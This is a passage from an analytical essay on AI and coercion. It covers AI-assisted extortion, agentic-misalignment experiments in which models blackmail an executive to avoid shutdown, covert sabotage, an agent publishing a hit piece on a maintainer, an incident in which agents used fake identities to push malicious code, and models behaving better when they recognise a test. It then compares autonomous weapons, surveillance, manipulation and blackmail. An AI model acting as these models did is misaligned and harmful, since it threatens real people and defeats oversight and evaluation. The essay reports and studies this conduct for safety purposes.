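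Even so, the gap between fraud and extortion is large, and there is no obvious reason why fraud victims would notice AI so much more often. The most likely explanation is that criminals earn more by deceiving people than by threatening them, and use AI accordingly. Participants at the 2020 workshop ranked blackmail among the most worrying AI crimes partly because it can be done at scale, but fraud can be too. These figures stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show whether extortion with AI agents has grown since then.

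### Blackmail by states

States have long used spies to blackmail people. In 1954 Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, in sexual situations with other men. Sex between men was a crime in Britain at the time, and the agents blackmailed him into passing them secrets until his arrest in 1962. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter with recordings from its hidden microphones, threatening to expose his private life.

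A state usually wants obedience or secrets, so the argument about money applies even less. It might wait years to learn whether a blackmailed official was useful, and it would have too few cases to train software on. But it doesn't need to make a profit. If one official's cooperation is worth millions, a state can pay people to search for his secrets by hand. Cheap software would matter more for targeting people who were never worth an officer's time, such as junior clerks, students abroad or relatives of exiles. A state with mass surveillance would already have much of the material it needed for blackmail.

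Public evidence that states use AI for blackmail is thin and indirect. The nearest case is North Korea, which places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some of these workers were stealing data from their employers and using it to extort them. Anthropic reported that North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep such jobs, and that they seemed unable to do basic technical work or communicate professionally without it. So AI has probably helped some extortionists working for a state get inside companies, but neither the FBI nor Anthropic says that AI wrote the demands. The scheme was also meant to earn money for the regime, which makes it closer to ordinary crime than to the political control that Russell had in mind.

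In November 2025 Anthropic also reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations for espionage, and that the model did most of the work. Stolen files can contain material for blackmail, but a spy who uses it reveals the theft and gives the victim a reason to go to the authorities. Using AI to read the files doesn't reduce that risk, so the risk may restrain states more than labour costs did.

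## AI systems that blackmail without being told to

In the extortion cases so far, a person wanted the blackmail, even when software did most of the work. An AI agent might also blackmail someone when nobody wants it to, which would be misalignment rather than misuse. This could happen when its user gives it a harmless job, something gets in the way, and a threat would remove the obstacle.

Defences against criminals do little to prevent blackmail that an AI agent starts on its own. An AI company can look for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but in these cases the customer has done nothing wrong. The agent also has no need to steal private information, because its user has already let it read the email it needs for its work. Few victims pay, which limits what criminals can earn, but that doesn't protect against an agent that needs only one person to give in.

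### The executive's affair

Anthropic first described the behaviour in May 2025, in the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that testers placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It could accept the replacement or use the affair to stop it, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

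A month later Anthropic published a larger study of what it calls agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts that an AI agent chooses in order to reach its goal or avoid replacement. The researchers put 16 models from several companies through simulated office scenarios. In the main one, the model handled a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American industry. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The instructions did not mention blackmail.

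The researchers ran the scenario many times, because a model doesn't always respond in the same way. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the share of runs that ended in blackmail for five models, and another news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, adds Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Developer | Runs ending in blackmail |
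|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Some of the other models blackmailed the executive much less often. Even after the researchers adapted the scenario for them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9% and o4-mini in 1%.

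The researchers also changed the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. For at least one model, the prospect of replacement alone was enough. In the May tests, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs when the emails said that its successor would share its values.

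In another version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

According to Nolan, the researchers concluded that the models had not stumbled into blackmail but had "calculated it as the optimal path". They based this on the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. That reasoning shows that the models produced an argument for blackmail, but it may not accurately reflect how they made their choice.

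### What later training changed

Anthropic's newer models no longer resort to blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude why*, which the company published in May 2026, reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025.

Anthropic considered two explanations for the earlier behaviour. Later stages of training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or the model might have picked up the behaviour in the first stage, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text, and later training had failed to remove it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour used ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but not for an agent with access to a company's email. The company traced the behaviour to "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving"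 in a post on X quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*.

The researchers then compared several kinds of training data on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of bad behaviour in three tests, one of them about blackmail:

- Examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.
- The same examples, rewritten so that the model also discussed its values and ethics, lowered it to 3%.
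- Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice worked equally well, with one twenty-eighth as much data.

In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The advice conversations are the best evidence that training changed more than the model's response to one test. They look very little like the blackmail scenario, because the user has the dilemma and the model has nothing to gain. Training on close copies of a test can improve the result on that test without improving behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial scenarios similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

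The Next Web (2026) called Anthropic's work useful but cautioned that it covered only one failure in one setup and that the explanation might be incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Outside researchers have repeated the test on a small scale. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, ran the blackmail scenario 24 times across four models. No run ended in blackmail. The models either refused or reached the answer length limit while still refusing. With only 24 runs, six per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. The paper recommends testing harder and less public scenarios.

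Models also misbehave in ways other than blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in 14 models from six companies, again in simulations. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it had been told to carry out, and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never sabotaged it secretly, though many openly interfered without permission.

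In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its fictional employer was publishing a misleading safety result. After its own attempts to tell outsiders failed, it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, told her how it could be made public, and helped her word the message that revealed the problem. This was not coercion, because it repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act and warned her of the risks. But after the company's leaders had told it to drop the matter, it kept giving her reasons to act. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable way to count this kind of pressure, because each message can look reasonable by itself.

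Agentic misalignment differs from harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. This is misuse because a person wanted the blackmail, although the model's part in it looks much like what Claude Opus 4 did to the engineer.

### Few options, familiar stories and unknown odds

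Anthropic's researchers wrote that their 2025 scenario forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. When Claude Opus 4 had more options in the May tests, it tended to argue for its survival honestly, such as by emailing pleas to the people in charge. Blackmail was a last resort, so the 96% rate does not describe how the model behaves in real deployments.

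The researchers could reply that this is the purpose of a stress test, just as engineers crash cars into walls that few drivers will hit. The comparison works because agents do sometimes reach a dead end in real use, for example when a company gives an agent an impossible task by mistake or withdraws a permission halfway through. The test shows what an agent might do in such a situation, but not how often the situation arises.

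Another objection is that the model was acting out a story. The emails put a secret affair next to a threat to replace the model, with little unrelated material. Anthropic's researchers raised this problem themselves and called it a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's advice that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. A model that has learned from millions of stories might use the affair for blackmail because a character in a story would.

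The company's own explanation, that the behaviour came from texts about evil AI, partly supports this objection, as does the finding that training on stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail. But if the email account is real, the threat reaches a real person whether or not the model is playing a part. The objection explains why models blackmail better than it justifies not worrying. It also fits poorly with the finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real, although a model playing a part might write that too.

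The hardest objection to answer is that the study says nothing about how often this would happen in practice. The expected number of cases is

N × q × b,

where N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, q the share in which an agent has both a strong reason to threaten someone and something to threaten them with, and b the share of those in which it does so. The study estimated only b, and only for one invented situation. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year. If q is one in a million, a b of 96% gives 960 cases of blackmail and a b of 7% gives 70. If q is one in a billion, even 96% gives about one case a year. Nobody has measured q.

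Lynch and colleagues don't claim to estimate real frequencies for their newer scenarios either. They deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models until they found some. A model may therefore have a low rate only because its scenario was poorly suited to eliciting failures from it. Each model also had only 20 runs, so zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

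### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software that many scientists use to draw charts. The agent had submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh had closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, only human contributors could work on that issue. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him of gatekeeping. Willison (2026) quotes its comment to Shambaugh: "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later published an apology.

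The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer and keep working without supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He said he mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The Decoder reports that he denied commissioning the post or reading it before it appeared. His statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but from the context this looks like a slip for "did not".

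The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. He left the agent running for six days after the post. He is anonymous, so nobody can check his account.

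The Shamblog also has a record of the agent's activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours in. The record makes it very likely that software was running the account, but a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent could have written and published the post on its own, but adds that it's trivial to prompt one to do so.

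This was not blackmail, because the agent published its accusations immediately and didn't offer to remove them if Shambaugh accepted the code. It was closer to coercion, because he faced public accusations for refusing the code, which might make other maintainers hesitate to do the same. The agent had still researched its target and written up the results in a damaging form, as a blackmailer might. If it had sent him the draft privately with a demand, that would have been attempted blackmail.

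### Fake identities and a malicious code change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a more serious case in its own research on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

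In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

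This was manipulation by deception, not blackmail or any other form of extortion, because AISI reports no threat against the maintainer. The fake identities worked like the networks of false accounts used in propaganda, except that no one told the agent to use them.

AISI's staff unintentionally made the incident possible by giving the agents open access to the internet, switching off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not forbidding them to manipulate people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, which accidentally gave the agents something like the forced choice in Anthropic's study. The mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior, because in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

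AISI calls this behaviour possible, sustained and new, but says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Publicly available models have their filters switched on.

### When a model recognises the test

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that it was in a test. If models generally behave better when they think they are in a test, a model that gets better at noticing tests will score better without becoming any safer. The rate that a test measures is

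s × t + (1 − s) × r,

where s is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, t the blackmail rate in those runs, and r the rate when it believes the situation is real. Take the figures for Claude Opus 4, 6.5% for t and 55.1% for r. If the model recognises the test in a tenth of runs, the measured rate is about 50%. If it recognises it in nine tenths, the rate falls to about 11%, although the model would still blackmail people just as often in situations it believed were real.

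Newer models have more chances to learn what this test looks like, because newspapers described the affair and the threatened replacement in detail in 2025 and companies train models on text from the internet. Researchers can discard the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, as Lynch and colleagues did when choosing their main case studies, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

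Researchers have also tested this by identifying and suppressing the internal activity that represents awareness of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario then rose from 0% to about 7%, so its perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. Most of the improvement since Claude Opus 4 still seems to be real, because that model's rate was 96%. But the 7% could be too low or too high, because the change may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other parts of its judgement.

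Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, so researchers have no simple correction to apply to other models. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. AISI says it doesn't yet know when its agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested is dangerous outside the laboratory, and one that treats real people as characters in an exercise may also be dangerous there. Developers would have to train the second kind of agent to behave well even when it believes that nothing is real.

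## How to tell the four threats apart

In the British government's test, the agent that invented several people to get its code approved used manipulation, not blackmail. Seven questions help classify such a case, and the answers differ for each of the four threats.

### What the machine does and what it harms

The four threats are easiest to tell apart by what the machine does to get its result. An autonomous weapon applies force, while a surveillance system gathers information. Manipulation changes what someone believes or wants, and blackmail threatens someone with harm if they refuse a demand. One operation can involve several of these, so it is best to classify each step separately. If a camera recognises a man in a crowd and a soldier then shoots him, the operation involves machine surveillance but no autonomous weapon, because the soldier applied the force.

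The threats also harm different things. Weapons take lives. Surveillance takes away privacy, and also liberty once people become afraid to speak or meet. Manipulation damages judgement, sometimes with no other loss. Suppose a campaign tricks a woman into voting for the candidate she would have chosen anyway. Her vote is the same, but the decision was not really hers. A blackmail victim can still judge his situation, but he cannot choose freely because the blackmailer has made his other options worse. He usually loses money or other property too.

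Method is a more reliable guide than harm because different threats can cause the same harm. Blackmail can end in death, as it did for the teenager in Kentucky, but it is still blackmail because the blackmailer worked by threatening him.

### Whether the victim has to know

Blackmail works only if the victim knows about it, because nobody can give in to a threat they haven't received. Manipulation usually fails if the victim notices it, though a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it. An autonomous weapon can kill people whether or not they are aware of it.

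Surveillance can be secret or open, depending on its purpose. A state that wants to catch plotters must keep them from knowing which conversations it hears, while one that wants to frighten people out of plotting needs everyone to know, or at least suspect, that they are being watched. A state can't fully do both, because people who know about the cameras will plot elsewhere.

Because blackmail victims have to know, the FBI can count their complaints, while successful manipulation leaves its victims with nothing to report.

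### Users, limits and repair

Armed forces are the main users of autonomous weapons. Governments and large companies carry out most mass surveillance, because they hold the records or can buy them. Anyone who can reach an audience can try manipulation. Most blackmailers are criminals, though spies use blackmail too. The answers to this question are the least stable of the seven, because they change as the technology gets cheaper. A News reports that the UN human rights office has warned that criminal organisations and non-state armed groups could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

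Software costs almost nothing to copy, so what limits each threat is something its users can't copy:

- Weapons need hardware, which someone has to build and deliver.
- Surveillance needs access to data. A state can't analyse calls that it doesn't intercept.
- Manipulation needs trust and attention, because a brilliant message does nothing if people ignore it or don't believe it.
- Blackmail needs leverage, and a victim who is able and willing to pay or obey.

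Each limit suggests a defence. For example, governments can restrict the sale of drone parts or personal data, and exchanges can freeze a blackmailer's bitcoin.

The four threats differ in how far their harm can be undone. Deaths caused by autonomous weapons are permanent. A state can delete its surveillance files, but officials will remember some of what they read, and other agencies may have copies. False beliefs spread by manipulation are easier to repair. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but votes cast in the meantime still count. Investigators sometimes recover money paid to extortionists, as they did for Colonial Pipeline, but they can't make a published secret private again.

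### Which law applies

In armed conflict, autonomous weapons come under the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. Human rights law, including the right to life, governs their use by police.

For surveillance, the main international rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN committee that interprets the covenant says any interference must be necessary and proportionate to its aim. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a Q&A on Israel's digital tools in Gaza, notes that "arbitrary" may mean something different during a war. In many countries, data-protection laws add duties for companies and public bodies.

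The law has more gaps for manipulation than for the other three threats. EU consumer law forbids traders to mislead customers or put undue pressure on them, but it doesn't cover government propaganda. The EU's AI Act covers some other manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, and election laws cover a little more.

Blackmail is a crime almost everywhere, and the difficulty is catching a blackmailer who may live abroad. When an occupying army threatens civilians to make them inform, Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also applies. It forbids using physical or moral coercion to get information from them.

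| Question | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance | Manipulation | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the machine do? | Applies force | Gathers knowledge | Changes beliefs or wants | Attaches a cost to refusal |
| What does it harm? | Life | Privacy and liberty | Judgement | Free choice and property |
| Must the victim know? | No | No, unless the aim is to frighten | Usually must not notice | Yes |
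| Who typically uses it? | Armed forces | Governments and large companies | Anyone with an audience | Criminals, sometimes spies |
| What limits its growth? | Hardware | Access to data | Trust and attention | Leverage and payment |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Partly, by deleting records | Often, unless people have acted | Money sometimes, exposure no |
| Which law applies? | Laws of war, right to life | Privacy and data protection | Consumer, election and AI law | Criminal law |

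### A target list that a person approves in seconds

People often confuse autonomous weapons with software that draws up lists of targets. The best-known example of such software is from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as people it could kill. Fortune (2024) put the list at up to 37,000 people and noted that the sources were unnamed and their accounts unverified.

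By these accounts, software scanned surveillance data on the more than two million residents of Gaza and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the score above which the army would treat someone as a militant. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of listed people and alerted operators when they entered a particular place, often the family home. An officer then approved the strike, and aircraft bombed the building.

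Human Rights Watch explains how the scoring probably works, drawing on a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Developers give the software examples of people the army already believes to be militants, along with a much larger number of people without that label. The software looks for traits that the examples share and scores everyone else by how closely they match, a method called positive unlabelled learning. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, suggests what such traits might be, including belonging to a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though families who have fled bombing may well change both. The method uses no confirmed examples of civilians, so its developers cannot directly measure how often it flags civilians by mistake.

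In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the army called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said analysts must check every target independently.

In September 2026 the army responded to *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham co-directed, in which 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff describe the targeting. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that the army said only people select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* reports another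 argument, that intelligence staff see only the early stages of a process in which lawyers and commanders later review each strike.

The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with its own officer's presentation. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation doesn't show how carefully people checked the names afterwards, and the officers and the army disagree about that. The film adds witnesses, but the same journalist made it, so it isn't an independent investigation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

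Both accounts still agree that the software gathers knowledge, a person approves the attack, and an aircrew applies the force. This makes Lavender a target-recommendation system. Human Rights Watch says it is not an autonomous weapon, and so does +972 Magazine in a follow-up to its own investigation.

Human approval limits killing only as far as it takes time, and a 20-second check hardly limits it at all. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which one officer says he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. At two hours a name, the same list would keep nearly 40 officers busy for a year.

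The officers also said they knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants, which would be 3,700 people in a list of 37,000. Checking that each target was male would remove any women among them but none of the men, and a simple program could do that as well as an officer. A better test of human control is whether the person approving has enough information, time and authority to decide differently. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this point to members of the US Congress in September 2026, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The share of recommendations that officers rejected would be good evidence of whether they had this control, but the army has not published it.

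Taking longer helps only if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. On 28 February 2026 the United States struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while using an AI-assisted targeting system called Maven. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express, which relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. People made the final decision, but they relied on the same outdated record as the software.

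Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, although supporters of such systems say they improve accuracy.

The laws of war apply whether or not Lavender counts as a weapon, but lawyers can disagree about what exactly breaks them. Human Rights Watch objects to how people use the system, and considers attacks unlawful if officers act on its recommendations without enough scrutiny and civilians die. *Netzpolitik*'s interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that Lavender itself violates the law. Under that analysis, an army would have to stop using the software, while under Human Rights Watch's it could keep using it with more care.

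### An armed drone, a faked image, a score and a ransom

Suppose a government keeps an armed drone over a square where people plan to protest, and never fires it. The government is using the threat of violence to make people go home, which is coercion but not blackmail, because blackmail threatens exposure. The threat works only if the protesters see or hear the drone, whereas a drone sent to kill someone works better unnoticed. If the drone could choose and attack targets without approval, it would also be an autonomous weapon even though it never fires, because the Pentagon's definition depends on what a weapon can do.

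Such a threat works only if people believe that the owner might shoot, so it usually depends on earlier attacks. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by researchers from Stanford and New York universities, reported that people in north-west Pakistan avoided gatherings because of the many US drone strikes there. The laws of war also forbid threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

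An attack can kill some people and coerce others. Human Rights Watch describes another Israeli program, The Gospel, which lists buildings to attack. Intelligence analysts told reporters that the list included large civilian buildings, called "power targets", which the army struck to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

The threat a fabricated image poses depends on who has to believe it and whether it comes with a demand. In sextortion with a fake nude, the victim knows the image is false but fears that others won't. This is blackmail, even though there is no real secret to reveal. The fake kidnappings that the FBI has warned about are extortion that also relies on deception, because the family must believe the photograph. A phone call to the supposed hostage ends the scheme. If someone posts a fake image of a politician and demands nothing, that is manipulation, because the image influences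 voters by deceiving them.

A state score that changes behaviour because people know about it combines surveillance with coercion. Only the coercion depends on the victim knowing. A secret score, such as Lavender's, can determine whom officials pursue but can't persuade anyone to behave differently, because nobody knows their score. Once the state announces the score and its penalties, people start to obey to avoid being punished. This isn't manipulation as long as the rules are public. Rewards are harder to classify, since a discount for good citizens makes obedience attractive without punishing refusal. But if the state takes away something everyone had, such as the right to buy a train ticket, and returns it only as a reward for obedience, it is punishing those who refuse.

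Ransomware is extortion, but it is also blackmail only if the criminals threaten to publish the files. A good backup protects the victim against losing the files but not against publication. Some ransomware also chooses its own victims. In May 2017, WannaCry spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. It was extortion rather than an autonomous weapon, even though no person approved each attack and disrupting a hospital can endanger lives, because it worked by threatening victims with the loss of their files unless they paid. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also leaves out cyber weapons, though that exclusion only sets the scope of the directive.

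### One city's records put to four uses

In a hypothetical port city of a million people, the government has linked phone locations, travel cards, clinic appointments and private messages. Dockers are planning a strike, and the organisers meet in a flat above a bakery. An official asks the system for everyone whose phone was near the flat on at least three evenings, and gets 400 names. Forty of them are only bakery customers, who were included because phone locations aren't exact enough to tell one floor from another.

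The list is already surveillance. The dockers have lost the chance to meet in private, though nobody has contacted them yet.

The official then has software read the 400 people's messages and finds that 120 of the people have doubts about the strike fund. Fake accounts posing as fellow dockers tell them that an organiser has stolen from the fund. This is manipulation, and it works only while the dockers believe the accounts are genuine.

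The linked records also show that 20 people have something to hide, such as a second job or a visit to a clinic. The software writes to each of them and offers to keep the secret in return for the organisers' plans. This is blackmail, which works only if the victims know that someone has been watching them.

Finally, the strike turns into an uprising, and the government loads the list into drones that hunt for those 400 phones and attack whoever is carrying them. The drones are autonomous weapons, and their target profile came from an official's question about an evening meeting.

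A false rumour about a strike fund means nothing to the 40 bakery customers, and sending it to them wastes a fraction of a penny. A blackmail message demanding plans they know nothing about frightens them, and they might take it to a newspaper. The drones kill them. The same list, with 10% errors, is therefore good enough for propaganda, risky for blackmail and catastrophic for weapons.

The four uses can also interfere with one another. Blackmail threats reveal the surveillance, so dockers start leaving their phones at home, which makes the records worse. They also stop trusting strangers online, which makes them harder to manipulate. A government that wanted all four would do best to start with the uses that depend on secrecy. But blackmail can also make up for lost data, because frightened people can inform on their friends, as the Stasi's informers did.

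A real case comes close to this example. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's cloud service. The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Sources said the aim was to store a million calls an hour. If calls lasted two minutes on average, more than 33,000 people would have to be listening at every moment to hear them all, so most of the recordings would be useless without software to search them.

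Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. The evidence on blackmail is weaker. The +972 article says that the material could be used for blackmail. The *Guardian*'s version, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes it, says that "some in the unit claimed" it already had been. Neither account names a blackmail victim or describes manipulation. People approved the airstrikes, so the case doesn't involve autonomous weapons either.

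Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. In September 2025 it disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli military, after its own review found evidence for parts of the reporting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it.

### Surveillance as a harm in itself

Surveillance makes the other three threats more precise by supplying information about their targets, but none of them needs it. A landmine explodes regardless of who steps on it, a propagandist can send everyone the same message, and spammers blackmail people by claiming to have webcam footage that doesn't exist.

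Surveillance can do harm before anybody uses the records for one of these purposes. People who suspect they are being watched change what they read and say, as Wikipedia's readers seem to have done after Snowden's revelations. The records also give their holder power over people he has not yet approached. An intelligence officer who had served in the West Bank told +972 that almost nobody there was "clean" in terms of what the army knew about them. He said that when soldiers needed to arrest someone without a good enough reason, they found the excuse in the stored calls. If the files contain something on everyone, the people who hold them can decide whom to punish and then find grounds in the files.

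Perfectly secret surveillance whose records nobody ever uses is a harder case, because it frightens no one and leads to no arrests. But a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom takes away her control over who sees her, and most people would say this wrongs her even if she never finds out and he never shows anyone the film.

Some surveillance can still be justified. Several of +972's sources insisted that the stored calls had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, and a state has a duty to prevent attacks. The UN committee's standard, that an interference with privacy must be necessary and proportional, allows some surveillance for this purpose. Keeping the calls of people the state has some reason to suspect is much easier to justify than keeping those of a whole population.

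## Whether the four belong on one list

A government that stores a whole population's phone calls needs software to listen to them, because it could never hire enough people. The best argument for putting the four threats on one list extends this point to all of them:

1. Each harm used to take a lot of human work, and a shortage of people to do it kept the harm small.
2. AI can do this work.
3. Laws and institutions relied on the shortage, so they will not contain the harm once it ends.
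4. Therefore all four harms will grow, and for the same reason.

### What a shortage of people held back

Surveillance fits the argument best, because even the Stasi had too few informers to hear most of what people said.

Killing fits the list less well, because killing on a huge scale stopped depending on large numbers of soldiers long before AI. In August 1945 an American bomber with a crew of twelve destroyed most of Hiroshima. Choosing victims one by one still took many people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million. Autonomous weapons could make so many killers unnecessary. But the need for many killers was a weak limit in Rwanda, where the organisers found the people they needed within weeks.

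A radio station with a small staff could reach millions of listeners in the 1930s, so the need for labour did little to limit propaganda. It did limit persuasion through private conversation, because a canvasser can talk to only one person at a time, while a language model can talk to thousands. The argument about labour therefore applies to manipulation that responds to each person, and hardly at all to broadcasting.

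Blackmail used to take time for each victim, but spammers can already send the crudest threats to many people with a mailing list and ordinary software. AI matters more for blackmail that uses a real secret, because someone has to find the secret first.

People can also limit a harm by refusing to take part in it. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The East German state had assembled police, soldiers and factory militia, but they did not attack the marchers. Local leaders had no clear order from Berlin, and many of the men did not want to shoot. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but that knowledge was of little use without people willing to act on it.

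Cheap software mainly helps criminals, who are limited by cost. A government can often afford the people it needs, so it may gain more from machines that carry out orders people might refuse.

### What the law left to cost

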